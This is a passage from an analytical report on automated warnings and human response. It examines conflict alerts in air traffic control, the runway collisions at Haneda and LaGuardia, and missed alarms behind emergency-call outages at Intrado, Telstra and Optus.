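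In practice, false alerts are often predictable, whereas Wickens and Colcombe made their system's errors random. In one recording in the FAA study, a pilot asked why aircraft got low-altitude warnings on an approach they were flying correctly. The controller explained that the system had the wrong minimum altitudes for the area and added, "I don't know if or when they'll ever fix it." A controller who knows this can discount those warnings and still take others seriously. The danger is that a real emergency can look like one of the usual false alerts, as the one over the Potomac did.

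A heavier workload could bring the cry-wolf effect back, as a third task did for some of those students. The FAA team studied hours with many alerts, which were probably busy, but it did not measure how overloaded each controller was. A few controllers in the en route study could also have been too busy to check, without this showing in the study's average.

How often people encounter true alerts may also matter. In the Wickens and Colcombe experiments, a new aircraft appeared every ten seconds and more than half were on conflicting paths. In the en route study, 55% of alerts were true, so those controllers also had regular reminders that an alert could be real. The West African controllers had two true alerts in 11 months. If false alerts make controllers ignore true ones, the effect should be easiest to find at a centre like theirs.

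### Whether to change the alerts

The two American field studies lead to opposite recommendations. Allendoerfer and colleagues want the FAA to make reducing nuisance alerts a top priority. Wickens and colleagues see no need for substantial changes to the software, except perhaps to help controllers with conflicts that are hard to picture.

The FAA team supports its case with research suggesting that people do better without an automated aid if it is less than 70% reliable. But such research usually counts correct silences as well as correct alerts. Wickens and Colcombe, for example, called their alert 75% reliable because it was correct for 60 of 80 aircraft, including those for which it stayed silent. The FAA team counted only the alerts, so its estimate that more than 80% were unnecessary does not mean the system was less than 20% reliable.

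There is still a good case for reducing nuisance alerts. Each one interrupts the controller's work, even if the controller never ignores a true alert. And the evidence that false alerts don't make controllers ignore true ones comes from en route centres. It may not apply to towers, where controllers often look away from the radar and rely on visual separation.

One option for reducing nuisance alerts is to warn later. The FAA's *Getting the Timing Right on CAs* describes an eight-week simulation that tested a shorter look-ahead time for terminal conflict alerts. An earlier field study had suggested that cutting this time from 40 seconds to 30 or 35 might reduce nuisance alerts without compromising safety. But an instruction to a pilot takes about 11 seconds on average, and an aircraft set up for landing needs another 10 to 12 to level off and begin to climb. A 40-second warning therefore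 leaves the controller about 18 seconds to notice the alert and decide what to do, while a 30-second warning leaves only about eight.

Letting controllers pause an alert would be a less risky change. They can already suppress one by hand, but it may not come back if the conflict gets worse. Allendoerfer and colleagues proposed a snooze function that would bring the alert back if the aircraft stayed in conflict or the danger became more urgent. Eighteen years later, Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin wrote that controllers still could not mark a conflict as handled and keep the system monitoring it in the background.

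The FAA team also proposed three levels of alert, with sound and faster flashing for the most urgent. The evidence for graded alerts is mixed. Some experiments found that they reduce the harm from false alerts, especially under high workload. Wickens and Colcombe found no overall benefit from adding a middle level. In their first experiment, it sped up responses when steering was easy but slowed them when steering was hard. However, their middle level meant that a warning was uncertain. The FAA team's levels are based on how little time remains, and a busy controller may find that easier to act on.

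### What the studies cannot show about rare disasters

The 22 facilities in the FAA study produced 36,705 conflict alerts in about a week, even though the en route centres supplied data for only their two busiest hours each day. At that rate, they would produce at least 1.9 million a year. If just one alert in a million were a true one that controllers ignored with fatal results, there would be about two such accidents a year. A sample of even a few thousand alerts would almost certainly include no such case.

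Finding no errors in 1,573 alerts is statistically consistent with an error rate as high as about 1 in 500. The en route study had only about 270 true alerts, so even if controllers handled all of them correctly, the failure rate could be as high as 1 in 90. Both studies can rule out frequent failures, but not the much rarer ones that aviation has to worry about.

Accident investigations have the opposite problem because they start with failures. AINonline's *NTSB Has 'Serious Concern' With ATC Alerts* (2006) reports that in several of the 11 accidents behind the NTSB's 2006 letter, the software warned in time but controllers gave pilots no proper safety alert. In one, a Learjet hit a mountain in October 2004, killing all five people on board. These cases show that controllers sometimes fail to act on true alerts, but not how often this happens or whether the same controllers would have acted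 if they had heard fewer false alerts before.

The FAA team's definition of a response included asking a pilot to confirm that another aircraft was in sight, so the Potomac controller's question to the helicopter crew would have qualified. A study using this definition can therefore record a prompt response even when the aircraft collide. If nuisance alerts make controllers choose weaker responses rather than slower ones, this method would not detect the change.

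Simulations can include as many true conflicts as researchers want, but controllers in a simulator expect something to go wrong. In the FAA's eight-week simulation, they knew the study was about conflict alerts. A better test might use real losses of separation that followed an alert. Researchers could check whether the controllers who responded poorly had heard more false alerts in the preceding weeks than those who responded well. They would also have to account for workload, since busy sectors probably produce both more alerts and more mistakes.

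## Runway warnings at Haneda and LaGuardia

On 2 January 2024, a Japan Airlines Airbus A350 landed at Tokyo's Haneda airport and struck a coast guard aircraft that had stopped on the runway. Five of the six people on the smaller aircraft died, and all 379 on the A350 escaped. A warning had been showing on screens in the control tower for more than a minute, but none of the three controllers investigators asked about it remembered seeing it. On 22 March 2026, a regional jet landing at LaGuardia Airport in New York struck a fire truck crossing the runway, and both pilots died. LaGuardia's tower had a similar warning system, but it gave no alert.

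### How a runway warning system works

Aircraft on the ground often stop, turn and wait near a runway in use, so projecting their motion forward would produce a great many useless warnings. A runway warning system instead checks whether two aircraft or vehicles are about to occupy the same runway:

1. Sensors locate the traffic. A surface radar detects large objects on the ground, and receivers around the airport calculate the position of each transponder from its signals. Other radars cover aircraft in the air.
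2. Software combines these reports into tracks. A track is the record of one aircraft's or vehicle's movements, and the software uses it to estimate where that aircraft or vehicle will go next.
3. The software applies a rule to each runway. Haneda's system warns if something is past the holding line, where traffic waits to enter, and a landing aircraft should reach the start of the runway within 48 seconds.
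4. The tower's displays show the warning. LaGuardia's system also makes a sound, but Haneda's did not.

Building a track is much easier if the object has a transponder, because each reply identifies the sender. A radar echo doesn't identify its source, so the software has to match each echo to an object. Two trucks parked close together may produce a single echo that splits in two when one moves. The West African conflict alert often made the opposite error, treating one aircraft as two.

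In its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Interim Report* (2024), the Japan Transport Safety Board (JTSB) explains why Haneda's system sometimes gave unnecessary warnings. An aircraft's nose is some distance ahead of its transponder antenna, and the calculated position is slightly inaccurate, so the designers added a safety margin. The system could therefore count an aircraft waiting correctly just behind the line as being on the runway and give a false alarm. It also produced nuisance alerts when two aircraft did overlap but the controller had planned it safely, probably including cases where a departing aircraft would be gone before the next one landed.

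### Sixty-eight seconds at Haneda

The coast guard aircraft, a Dash 8, was carrying supplies for victims of the previous day's earthquake. Its crew first called the tower 14 seconds after the controller cleared the A350 to land, so they did not hear that clearance. The controller told them they were "number one", meaning first in line for takeoff, and to taxi to the holding point on taxiway C5.

The first officer repeated the instruction correctly, but the captain later remembered being told to enter the runway and wait. The captain had assumed that controllers were giving the relief flight priority. The crew were also running late and received a radio message from their base as they entered the runway.

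The Dash 8 crossed the holding line 74 seconds before the collision. Seven seconds later, a warning on the tower's screens turned the runway yellow and changed the colour of both aircraft's labels. The Dash 8 then lined up on the centreline and stood there for about 40 seconds until the A350 hit it from behind. The A350's pilots could not see the warning. They were looking for a small aircraft's white lights among the white lights of the runway on a moonless night.

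Two seconds before the Dash 8 crossed the line, a radar controller asked the tower to accept arrivals closer together. The tower controller looked down at the surface display to check how many departures were waiting, then refused. The warning appeared on the same display nine seconds after the request, and by then the controller may have looked away. The controller also had to monitor the A350, four other aircraft under their direction and a queue on the taxiway.

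About 15 seconds before the collision, a controller in the radar room saw on a surface display that the Dash 8 appeared to be on the runway. The controller assumed that the A350 would abandon its landing and asked the tower what was happening with the A350. The tower controller could see nothing wrong with the plane and did not understand the question. Like the Potomac controller's question to the helicopter crew, this one left out the most important fact, that another aircraft was on the runway.

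### Why nobody in the tower acted

The tower controller told the JTSB that the system was difficult to rely on because it made no sound and sometimes warned when the runway was not in double use. The ground controller said that its warnings often had nothing to do with what was on the runway. The tower coordinator, who makes arrangements with the radar room, agreed and did not normally expect to act on a warning. In the JTSB's account, only the coordinator expressed that expectation, though FlightGlobal attributes it to controllers in general.

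Haneda had used the warning system since the 2010 fiscal year, but when the collision happened, the tower still had no rule for responding to a warning, no formal training on the system and no material explaining what triggered it. A controller who saw the runway turn yellow had to work out alone what it meant and whether to act. If nothing happened after each false warning, controllers would naturally have learned not to respond.

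The aviation bureau also chose to leave out sound, introducing the system as a visual aid after a committee's report in 2008. But the tower at New Chitose, the airport the A350 had just come from, belongs to the defence ministry. Since 2013 it has had a similar system that uses three different sounds depending on the degree of danger.

Japan had made much the same mistake before. In its second interim report (2025), the JTSB compares the runway system with the conflict alert involved in the 2001 near-collision of two Japan Airlines jets. Controllers then had no rules for responding to the alert, and nobody had taught them that it might not always work as specified. The JTSB is now examining whether the aviation bureau had an effective way to evaluate a system after introducing it and get feedback from the controllers using it.

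The under-reliance at Haneda is therefore well documented, and so is the organisation's part in teaching it. Distrust is a less certain explanation for why nobody saw this warning, because even a controller who trusted the system completely would have had to be looking at a screen to see it. The three controllers were also speaking after a fatal accident, when anyone who had missed a warning would have reason to call it useless. The JTSB gives no count of false warnings against which to check their opinion.

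Distrust probably did matter, though. The system showed its warnings in 14 places in the tower, including a large monitor above the ground controller's position. One busy controller might miss a yellow runway for a few seconds, but it is harder to believe that three controllers missed it for 68 seconds if they thought yellow meant something. People look less at a display when they expect nothing useful from it, and there was no sound to draw their attention back.

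Each warning was worth checking even if most were false, because checking took only a glance. False alarms usually happen when a small position error makes an aircraft at the holding line appear to have crossed it. That was easy to rule out here because the Dash 8 appeared in the middle of the runway, too far from the line for such an error to explain. It reached the centreline 40 seconds before the A350 touched down. By the FAA's figures for conflict alerts, an instruction and the aircraft's response take a little over 20 seconds, so there was still time to send the A350 around.

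The warning is one of many factors in the JTSB's provisional account. The collision also depended on the Dash 8's crew misunderstanding their instructions and the A350's crew not seeing the Dash 8. According to the second interim report, the tower had a position for monitoring aircraft movements, but it was assigned to a different runway.

The red stop-bar lights, which mark where aircraft must wait, were out of service for renewal, but this probably made no difference. Controllers normally used them only when visibility was 600 metres or less, and that evening it was at least ten kilometres.

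### What Japan has changed

Japan's transport ministry first responded with an emergency measure, posting staff at Haneda and other airports to watch the radar display constantly. According to the minutes of its review committee (2024), members valued these watchers as objective judges of safety but pointed out that keeping them would require more staff.

On 31 October 2024, the ministry added a sound to the warning and withdrew the watchers, according to its progress table (2024). The sound should help a controller who is looking out of the window, and it resolves one of the tower's two complaints about the system. But the tower now has less protection if the software misses an aircraft on the runway, which a person watching the screen might have noticed.

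Adding a sound also doesn't reduce false warnings. If the tone goes off whenever an aircraft waits close to the line, controllers may soon find it as routine as the conflict alert had become in Washington. To address this, the ministry decided to add a separate display and sound for imminent danger, and planned to introduce them airport by airport in the year to March 2026. This could work well if the urgent alarm is rare.

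The latest official account is Japan's *Updates of Measures to Prevent Runway Incursions in Response to the Accident* (2026), a paper for a September conference of aviation regulators. It confirms that the ministry has strengthened the alerts at the major airports, but gives no details of the urgent alarm. It also lists a new coordinating position in towers, with 56 controllers at seven airports, and compulsory teamwork training for pilots. It does not list a procedure for responding to a runway warning or training on how the system works. Those were two of the clearest gaps at Haneda and would be among the cheapest to fill. The JTSB was still investigating at the time of the conference, so its final report may yet recommend both.

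Japan is also installing more runway status lights, which warn pilots and drivers directly. Since 31 March 2026, vehicles that approach runways at eight major airports have had to carry transmitters that report their position. The rule took effect nine days after a fire truck without a transmitter drove in front of a landing jet at LaGuardia.

### Why LaGuardia's system gave no alert

Seven emergency vehicles had to cross runway 4 to reach an airliner that had declared an emergency near a terminal. Air Canada Express flight 8646 was about to land on that runway. The tower had two controllers, which was normal for the late shift. One was coordinating the emergency, so the other was giving instructions on both the tower and ground frequencies.

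The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026) gives the sequence. The fire truck involved used the call sign Truck 1.

| Seconds before collision | Jet | Truck 1 | Controller and lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 137 | Five miles from landing | At the fire station | Controller clears the jet to land |
| 33 | 287 ft high | Stopped 460 ft from the runway | Red runway entrance lights come on |
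| 20 | 130 ft high | Waiting | Controller clears the vehicles to cross |
| 17 | 87 ft high | Crew repeats the clearance and starts moving | Lights are red |
| 12 | 30 ft high | Speeding up | Controller instructs another plane, then tells the truck to stop |
| 7 | Main wheels touch down | Crosses the holding line at 24 mph | Lights are red |
| 4 | Begins braking | About 100 ft from the runway at 29 mph | Controller tells the truck to stop again |
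| 3 | Still braking | Almost at the runway | Lights go out |
| 2 | Nose wheel touches down | Enters the runway at 30 mph | |

LaGuardia's warning system, ASDE-X, combines surface radar with signals from transponders. It was tracking the jet, but none of the seven vehicles had a transponder. They were parked close together at varying distances, and their radar echoes kept merging and separating. The display showed only two targets for the seven vehicles. The software could not establish a high-confidence track for any of them, so it could not match the truck's path with the jet's and did not predict a conflict.

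The system failed to warn of the danger because it lacked necessary information about the trucks, not because anything had broken. Technicians had carried out the weekly maintenance the day before, and the same system switched on the runway entrance lights correctly.

In May 2025 the FAA urged airports with such systems to fit their vehicles with transponders, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports. After the crash, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said transponders should be standard equipment, though the NTSB had never recommended them. She also said it would take more work to determine whether an alert could have prevented the collision.

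Her caution seems right, because an alert would have had little time to help. The controller noticed the mistake unaided and began telling the truck to stop about ten seconds before the collision. If ASDE-X had used Haneda's rule and waited until the truck crossed the holding line, the alert would have sounded seven seconds before the collision, after the controller's first call. An alert triggered by the truck's first movement could have come up to 17 seconds before the collision. That would have given the controller perhaps five extra seconds, including the time needed to understand the alert. A stop call at that point might have worked, since the truck had barely started moving.

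### The red lights on the taxiway

The truck's crew did get an automatic warning from the runway entrance lights, which are red lights set along a taxiway where it meets a runway. At LaGuardia, they come on when an aircraft approaches to land, and each set goes out two or three seconds before the aircraft reaches that crossing. They depend only on the jet's track, so the confusion over the trucks did not affect them.

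Security video shows that the lights on taxiway D were red while Truck 1 was still waiting. They stayed red for about 30 seconds, until the truck was almost at the runway. The truck was driving towards them for the last 14 of those seconds.

The NTSB has not yet explained why the crew did not stop for the red lights. The turret operator, one of the two people in the truck, described the radio calls and the jet's lights in an interview, but the published summary does not mention the red lights. The crew may not have noticed them on a wet night, or may have seen them and assumed the clearance took priority. It would be premature to call this under-reliance until we know which happened.

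If the crew did see the lights, they had to choose between a controller's instruction and an automatic warning that contradicted it, as the Tupolev's pilots did over Überlingen. The Japanese ministry describes runway status lights as working independently of controllers' instructions. That independence is useful mainly when a controller has made a mistake, which is when the lights will contradict the clearance. Drivers who obey a red light only when the controller agrees therefore get almost no protection from it. Red lights usually come on when the controller would also want drivers to wait, so drivers will rarely meet such a contradiction in normal work and would need to practise stopping in spite of a clearance.

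The truck also had a tablet that could sound an alert when the truck approached a runway, but the tablet could not detect an impending collision. An alert at every runway would almost always be a nuisance alert for a crew with permission to cross. The NTSB has not said whether the tablet sounded an alert that night.

Spoken warnings came late and were hard to interpret. The controller's first call to stop came straight after an instruction to another plane. The turret operator heard "stop stop stop" but didn't know who it was for. The operator realised it was for them only when a later call included "Truck 1", and by then they had entered the runway. At the time of the second recorded call, the truck was covering 100 feet about every two and a half seconds, so the driver had almost no distance left to react and brake. Beginning the first call with "Truck 1" and repeating it might have helped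 more than an ASDE-X alert.

### Whether the controllers relied on the system's silence

No published evidence shows that LaGuardia's controllers were relying on the absence of an ASDE-X alert. The NTSB's preliminary report contains no interview with either controller and does not discuss how they used the system. The controller may have forgotten the jet or misjudged how far away it was, and someone could make either mistake in a tower with no warning system. Working two frequencies during an emergency would make both mistakes more likely.

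The controller may still have relied on the absence of an alert. To show this, investigators would need evidence that the controller looked at the display before giving the clearance and took the lack of an alert to mean the runway was free. They might also find that controllers at LaGuardia had begun to check runways less carefully because they expected ASDE-X to catch mistakes. Interviews and recordings of earlier shifts could help settle this.

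A controller who relied on the absence of an alert when clearing the truck to cross would have misunderstood what the system could do. The truck was then stationary and well short of the runway, so no conflict yet existed. Even with perfect tracks of all seven vehicles, ASDE-X should not have issued an alert. The system monitors what traffic is doing and cannot assess whether an instruction will be safe before it is given.

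### Too ready to warn, or too slow

The warning systems at Haneda and LaGuardia handled uncertainty in opposite ways. When it was unclear whether an aircraft had crossed the holding line, Haneda's safety margin made a warning more likely, which helps to avoid missed conflicts. LaGuardia's software needed a high-confidence track to predict a conflict, so it gave no warning when the track was uncertain, which presumably helps to avoid false alarms. The two collisions show the drawback of each approach, although it is not certain in either case that a better warning would have saved anyone.

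The two airports therefore needed different remedies. Transponders would not have helped at Haneda, where the system tracked both aircraft and warned in good time. The tower needed an audible alert, fewer false warnings and a rule for how controllers should respond. At LaGuardia, the alert was already audible but did not go off, so training controllers to respond to it could not have helped.

Better position data is one of the few improvements that could reduce both kinds of error. Designers could shrink a safety margin like Haneda's, and a system like LaGuardia's would have the tracks it needs. But if every vehicle had a transponder, the system would also track many more trucks working legitimately near runways, and some of them would set off new false alarms if the margins stayed wide. Airports that fit transponders should therefore count the warnings before and after, and adjust the warning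 rule if too many are false.

Until every vehicle has a transponder, the display could show controllers when it has lost track of traffic near a runway. Controllers at LaGuardia could have noticed that the display showed two targets for seven vehicles, but only by stopping to count them during an emergency. A marker reading "untracked vehicles" beside taxiway D would have shown them that the lack of an alert did not mean the runway was clear. The marker would have to appear only when traffic was close to an active runway, or controllers would learn to overlook it too.

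## Missed alarms in telephone network operations

An air traffic controller who hears a conflict alert has seconds to deal with one pair of aircraft. Staff in a network operations centre usually have much longer, but they may have thousands of alarms on their screens. In the United States in 2014, and in Australia in 2018 and 2025, emergency calls failed for hours while the staff who could have restored them had already received alarms about the fault.

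Aviation also depends on such networks. On 13 November 2026, an outage in the US air traffic network grounded flights nationwide. The contractor attributed the outage to incompatible routers.

### How staff receive, rank and clear alarms

An operations centre typically handles an alarm in five steps:

1. A device detects that something is wrong, such as a failed part or a lost connection, and sends a message to a central alarm system.
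2. Software gives the alarm a rank, often minor, major or critical, from settings that engineers chose beforehand.
3. Software groups alarms that seem to have the same cause. A cut cable may trigger hundreds of alarms, so staff ideally see a single "parent" alarm for the cable.
4. Staff examine the most serious alarms and open a ticket, a work order that someone then assigns to an engineer.
5. The alarm clears when the device reports that it is working again, or when a person closes it.

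*Alarm triage* means deciding which alarms to examine first, which to group and which to close. An alarm's rank is in effect an advance estimate of L, the loss that a response could prevent. The engineer who sets the rank knows what the device is, but may not know what traffic it will be carrying when it fails. A mistaken rank matters most in an *alarm flood*, when there are more alarms than staff can read and judge in the time available.

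Planned maintenance produces expected alarms. When engineers take a device out of service, the equipment connected to it reports a lost connection, which is a nuisance alert. Staff can silence these alarms during the work, but doing so creates other problems. Kitchen Soap (2013), a blog about running large websites, suggests that engineers count how many of the past week's alerts came from known work because nobody had silenced them, and how many returned because someone had switched a silenced alert back on by mistake.

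Silencing an alarm hides any real fault that would have triggered it, but if the alarm stays on, staff may explain it away when the fault is real. Suppose that one upgrade in 100 breaks something, and that the same alarm appears in every faulty upgrade and in 90% of the rest. When the alarm appears, the chance of a fault is then 1.1% rather than 1%, so the alarm is almost worthless as evidence.

Ignoring the alarm would still be a mistake. A 1.1% chance of a fault is probably far higher than on a night without maintenance, and a test call takes about a minute. Maintenance can cause real faults as well as nuisance alerts. Engineers could list in advance which alarms the work should set off and when each should clear. An alarm that isn't on the list, or that lasts too long, would then stand out.

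### The low-ranked alarms in Colorado

At 11:54 p.m. Pacific time on 9 April 2014, a call-routing centre in Englewood, Colorado, stopped passing calls to 81 of the local centres that answer 911, the American emergency number. *April 2014 Multistate 911 Outage* (2014), a report by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone companies, traces the failure to a counter in software belonging to Intrado, the company that ran the routing centre. The software numbered every call it sent over an older type of telephone line. Once the counter reached the maximum Intrado had set in its design, later calls got no line and timed out.

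The first alarms appeared an hour later. The monitoring software ranked them "low level", a default setting that Intrado's system administrator had accepted. The routing equipment then issued several thousand minor alarms about failed calls, but no major or critical ones. Washington state's 911 office told the FCC that the software had also grouped 4,500 alarms into a summary, so staff did not recognise how serious the problem was.

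One uncompleted call is a minor event, so ranking a single alarm low was defensible. But thousands of these alarms in one night meant the centre had largely stopped working, and no rule raised the rank as the number grew. Grouping alarms normally spares staff from reading the same message repeatedly, but in this case the repetition was the most important information.

The fault's "low-level" rank also prevented an automatic switch to Intrado's second routing centre in Miami, which could have taken over the calls. When staff identified the problem at about 6:00 a.m., they switched the calls to Miami by hand, and service returned almost immediately.

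More than 6,600 calls had failed by then, and over 11 million people had been at risk of not reaching 911. In Washington, Minnesota and North Carolina, 5,618 of 6,410 attempted calls did not get through. Nobody appears to have died as a result.

The alarm's ranking explains only part of the delay, because Intrado soon heard about the outage from outside. CenturyLink held the 911 contract for Washington state and paid Intrado to route the calls. By CenturyLink's account, it notified Intrado at 12:58 a.m., four minutes after the first alarm. According to Intrado's timeline, Intrado understood the extent of the problem at about 2:00 a.m., after CenturyLink told it about Washington. Even counting from 2:00 a.m., Intrado knew of a serious outage four hours before it found the cause. An unrelated 911 outage in Oregon that night misled both companies, which assumed for hours that the two were connected.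 A critical alarm naming the failed function might have corrected that assumption, and an automatic switch to Miami would have made the diagnosis much less urgent.

Another company, TCS, detected the failure without access to Intrado's equipment. TCS supplied routing instructions for emergency calls from Comcast's internet telephone customers. Its system compared the number of calls it had routed with the number of times the answering centres looked up a caller's location. An alarm went off when the lookups fell far behind the calls, and TCS told Comcast at 2:45 a.m. A Comcast engineer had already noticed irregular alerts but had not yet concluded that anything was wrong. The two companies then sent Comcast's emergency calls to a separate call centre.

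TCS's alarm worked because it measured whether calls were arriving, regardless of what might have stopped them. Intrado has since added an alarm based on the same principle, which compares successful calls with total calls over 15 minutes. The company also raised the counter's limit, began checking the counter weekly and arranged for calls that fail at one centre to go to the other. The FCC concluded that these changes would most likely have prevented the outage.

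In later settlements with the FCC, CenturyLink agreed to pay $16 million and Intrado $1.4 million. The fault was in Intrado's software, but CenturyLink, which had contracted out the routing, was still responsible for the service.

### Twenty-six thousand alarms at Telstra

Ranking an alarm highly helps little if thousands of others have the same rank. Telstra, Australia's largest telephone company, runs the national centre that first answers calls to the emergency number, Triple Zero (000). At 3:46 a.m. on 3 May 2018, a controller card failed in a transmission device at an exchange in Victoria and triggered an alarm. iTnews' *Telstra overlooked card failure that led to Triple Zero outage*, which quotes the government's investigation, reports that the alarm system held about 26,000 alarms at the time, 13,000 of them ranked critical.

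Reading just the critical alarms, at ten seconds each, would take one person 36 hours. Telstra considered this number of alarms typical, so staff worked every day with a list too long to read, and one more alarm made no visible difference. The exchange's transmission problems were also only intermittent, which made the failure easier to overlook.

The failed card also cut the device's connection to the monitoring system, so any later fault in the device would produce no alarm. Unlike the Ohio control room in 2003, Telstra did get an alarm about the lost connection. Staff should have concluded from it that a lack of further alarms no longer meant the device was working, but they would have had to find that alarm first.

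Telstra had other network problems over the next 24 hours and did not connect them with the card. Emergency services in the Australian Capital Territory began to have trouble with call routing. At 2:05 a.m. on 4 May, a fire in a cable pit near Orange, in New South Wales, made the problems much worse. Mitch Fifield (2018), then communications minister, attributed the disruption to the partly failed device, an interstate cable cut by the fire, and software faults in core routers. At 7:30 a.m., about 28 hours after the alarm, Telstra recognised that the card might be important. It fully restored the service at around midday.

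Staff had more than 22 hours to replace the card before the fire. A working card might not have prevented every failed call, given the other faults, but the network would have had a better chance of withstanding the loss of a cable.

Counts of the failed calls vary widely. iTnews reports that only 5,148 of 12,224 calls reached an operator, but the rest include people who hung up. According to The Northern Daily Leader's *1400 Triple Zero calls weren't connected during Telstra's May outage*, the communications regulator counted 3,912 calls that did not connect, just over 1,400 of them because of the network disruption. The 1,400 figure is the better measure of harm because some emergency calls fail to connect on any day.

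Telstra gave the regulator a court-enforceable undertaking to improve its monitoring. It installed software that can combine several lower-ranked alarms into a new critical one, which some operators now do with machine-learning models. It also automated the opening of repair tickets, because nobody had been assigned to replace the card for 24 hours. Combining alarms could also have helped in Colorado, where thousands of minor alarms never triggered a major one. But unless staff also clear old alarms or lower their ranks, the new critical alarms add to a list that is already too long.

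Telstra's improved monitoring of emergency calls did not cover every part of its network. TAP, which investigated a later outage for the company, found that in October 2025 a time server in Melbourne was losing its connection to Sydney several times a day and setting off alarms. Staff activated a GPS card to supply the time instead. In July 2026, mobile services failed after maintenance on the timing system. In *Triple Zero Senate Inquiry, opening statement from Vicki Brady*, Telstra's chief executive said the maintenance team had followed the correct procedures, but a GPS card had not worked as expected when the device regained power. According to Telstra's *What we've learned from the external investigation of our July outage*, poor visibility of the timing system was one reason the problem took longer to identify. Telstra has since added monitoring and alarms to that system.

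### How a firewall upgrade blocked emergency calls

Optus, Australia's second-largest telephone company, pays Nokia to operate much of its network. In September 2025, the two companies were upgrading 18 firewalls, devices that filter traffic between parts of a network. The first 15 upgrades went well, but the sixteenth, at an exchange in South Australia, blocked most emergency calls across several states for almost 14 hours.

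Optus's board asked Kerry Schott, a former director of the national broadband company, to review what happened. She found at least ten mistakes, most of them made before the first alert. The fullest account of her findings is in *CommsDay Story of the Week*, a newsletter from the Australian telecommunications society TelSoc.

The sixteenth firewall was of a type that engineers could upgrade without stopping traffic, as they had done six times in the same programme. This time an Optus engineer had doubts and chose to isolate the equipment "to err on the side of caution". Isolating it meant locking a gateway that carried voice calls, so engineers first had to divert the calls. Optus told Nokia to lock the gateway but did not clearly tell it to divert the calls.

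Nokia then chose a 2022 procedure that did not automatically include the diversion, although it had used a newer procedure at the same exchange weeks earlier. Three reviewers missed the omission. Nokia also classified the work as having "no impact", which let it skip a deeper engineering review. The companies split the job over two nights, so the gateway was to stay locked through the day in between, although it needed to be locked for only about six hours.

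Ordinary calls failed briefly and then reconnected through other gateways, but a phone has to register afresh for each emergency call, and many phones failed to find another route. James's *Early warnings not heeded in deadly triple-zero outage* reports that 455 of the 605 emergency calls counted by the review failed. Of the rest, 84 got through by a different route within Optus and 66 through a competitor's network. The review links two deaths to the outage. Early reports gave as many as four, including a baby whose grandmother had reached Triple Zero on another phone.

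### Two alerts and five customers

The outage lasted so long because nobody followed up the early signs. TelSoc's account gives this sequence for 18 September:

| Time | Sign of trouble | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes after the work began, shortly after midnight | First alert | Nokia attributed it to the planned work |
| About half an hour later | Second alert | Optus opened an incident and asked whether the firewall work was the cause; nobody investigated |
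| Checks after the work | Call failure rates were rising | Engineers did not notice |
| From 10:13 a.m. | Five customers reported that they couldn't reach Triple Zero | Call centre staff did not escalate any of the reports |
| 1:31 p.m. | South Australia's ambulance service contacted Optus | Optus made test calls and declared a major incident at 1:51 p.m. |
| 2:20 p.m. | | Optus told Nokia to unlock the gateway; service returned within minutes |

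Nokia's staff took the first alert for a false alarm caused by the upgrade. The upgrade did cause it, because the planned work included locking the gateway, but the staff wrongly assumed that this made the alert harmless.

Optus's question had the same weakness as the Potomac controller's question to the helicopter crew. The answer would have been yes whether the upgrade was going well or had cut off three states. The controller had only 20 seconds, but Optus and Nokia had all night to make a test call to Triple Zero from South Australia, and its result would have shown which of the two was happening.

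The rising failure rate was stronger evidence because the engineers checked it specifically to detect damage from the upgrade. A successful check should show failures returning to normal. An automatic rule that prevented the engineers from closing the job while failures were rising might have helped, whereas a better sensor would not have, because they already had the right measurement.

Optus also monitored emergency calls only as a national total. If the affected region made 5% of the country's emergency calls and three quarters of them failed, the national failure rate would rise by less than four percentage points. The 455 failed calls averaged about one every two minutes, which is easy to miss in a national count. Telstra, which answers the calls, saw nothing unusual on its dashboards either, and no clear drop in calls from Optus, according to iTnews' *Telstra emergency call ops did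 not spot Optus triple zero outage*.

The five customers described the problem correctly, but call centre staff, following a script, first asked whether they were in immediate danger. If they were not, staff looked for a fault in the caller's phone or the nearby network. Colleagues had already received two alerts, but nobody had told the call centre of an outage, so its staff assumed there wasn't one. Chief executive Stephen Rue said staff had not escalated the calls because Optus itself had not detected any failures (Davis, 2025, *Optus under investigation following Triple Zero failure*).

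The script would have suited most complaints, since a single failed call often comes from a faulty phone. It was wrong for emergency calls, where the possible loss is enormous and one test call can show whether the network is at fault. After hearing from the ambulance service, Optus took 49 minutes to order the gateway unlocked. If it had acted as quickly after the first customer's call, service could have returned soon after 11 a.m., more than three hours earlier. A proper check of the first alert could have prevented almost the entire outage.

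### "No alarms"

In his first statements after the outage, Rue said there had been "no alarms to alert us" that some emergency calls were failing. Schott found that early alerts at the operations centre had "received only cursory attention by Nokia and Optus", as quoted in Newell's *Optus triple-0 failure*. Rue later told a Senate inquiry that "alarms were not acted on at the time", according to The Nightly's *‘Unbelievable’*.

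Rue's first statement may have been true in a narrow sense. Optus had no regional alarm for emergency calls, and the two alerts may have concerned the gateway without mentioning Triple Zero. Rue may also have been unaware of the alerts, because information moved slowly inside the company. The company took until after 8 p.m. to identify about 100 of the affected callers and until midnight to find more than 600.

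The statement was still badly misleading, because a company that believes it had no alarms will buy more of them. Optus did need an alarm for regional failures, but it also needed staff to investigate the alerts they already had. Staff might well have explained another alert during the upgrade the same way.

### Whether the staff were careless

Schott called it astounding that staff could overlook alerts because of upgrade work, when that work might have caused the problem. She blamed a lack of care and of discipline in following procedure. According to Senator Sarah Henderson's statement *Minister, when it comes to calling triple zero*, Schott criticised a "culture of carelessness" at a later Senate hearing.

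*Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025), a post on Surfing Complexity, a blog about failures in complex systems, strongly disputes this. Its author, an engineer named Lorin, argues that the review judges the staff in hindsight and barely explores why their decisions seemed sensible to them. Alerts during operational work are often ambiguous, and the review does not establish whether these were. The engineers' supposed mistake was also to follow the procedure that Nokia had selected and reviewed.

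The criticism is largely fair, and the review contains some of the missing explanation. Fifteen similar upgrades had succeeded, the paperwork described this one as having "no impact", and ordinary calls soon recovered. Schott also thought morale in the offshore operations appeared poor, which may have discouraged staff from challenging errors. Nokia confirmed with Optus that it should lock the gateway and said the work would go ahead that night, but Optus did not reply.

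If the earlier upgrades had set off the same alerts, this was probably the cry-wolf effect. If they hadn't, the alerts were new and should have stood out. The second possibility is quite plausible, because the six earlier upgrades of this type had not involved locking a gateway. In that case, the staff were relying on experience from upgrades that differed in this crucial way.

Neither possibility justifies not making a test call. But a company that wants night staff to make one should write it into the procedure, because people who believe an upgrade has no impact have little reason to think of it themselves.

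### What Optus changed

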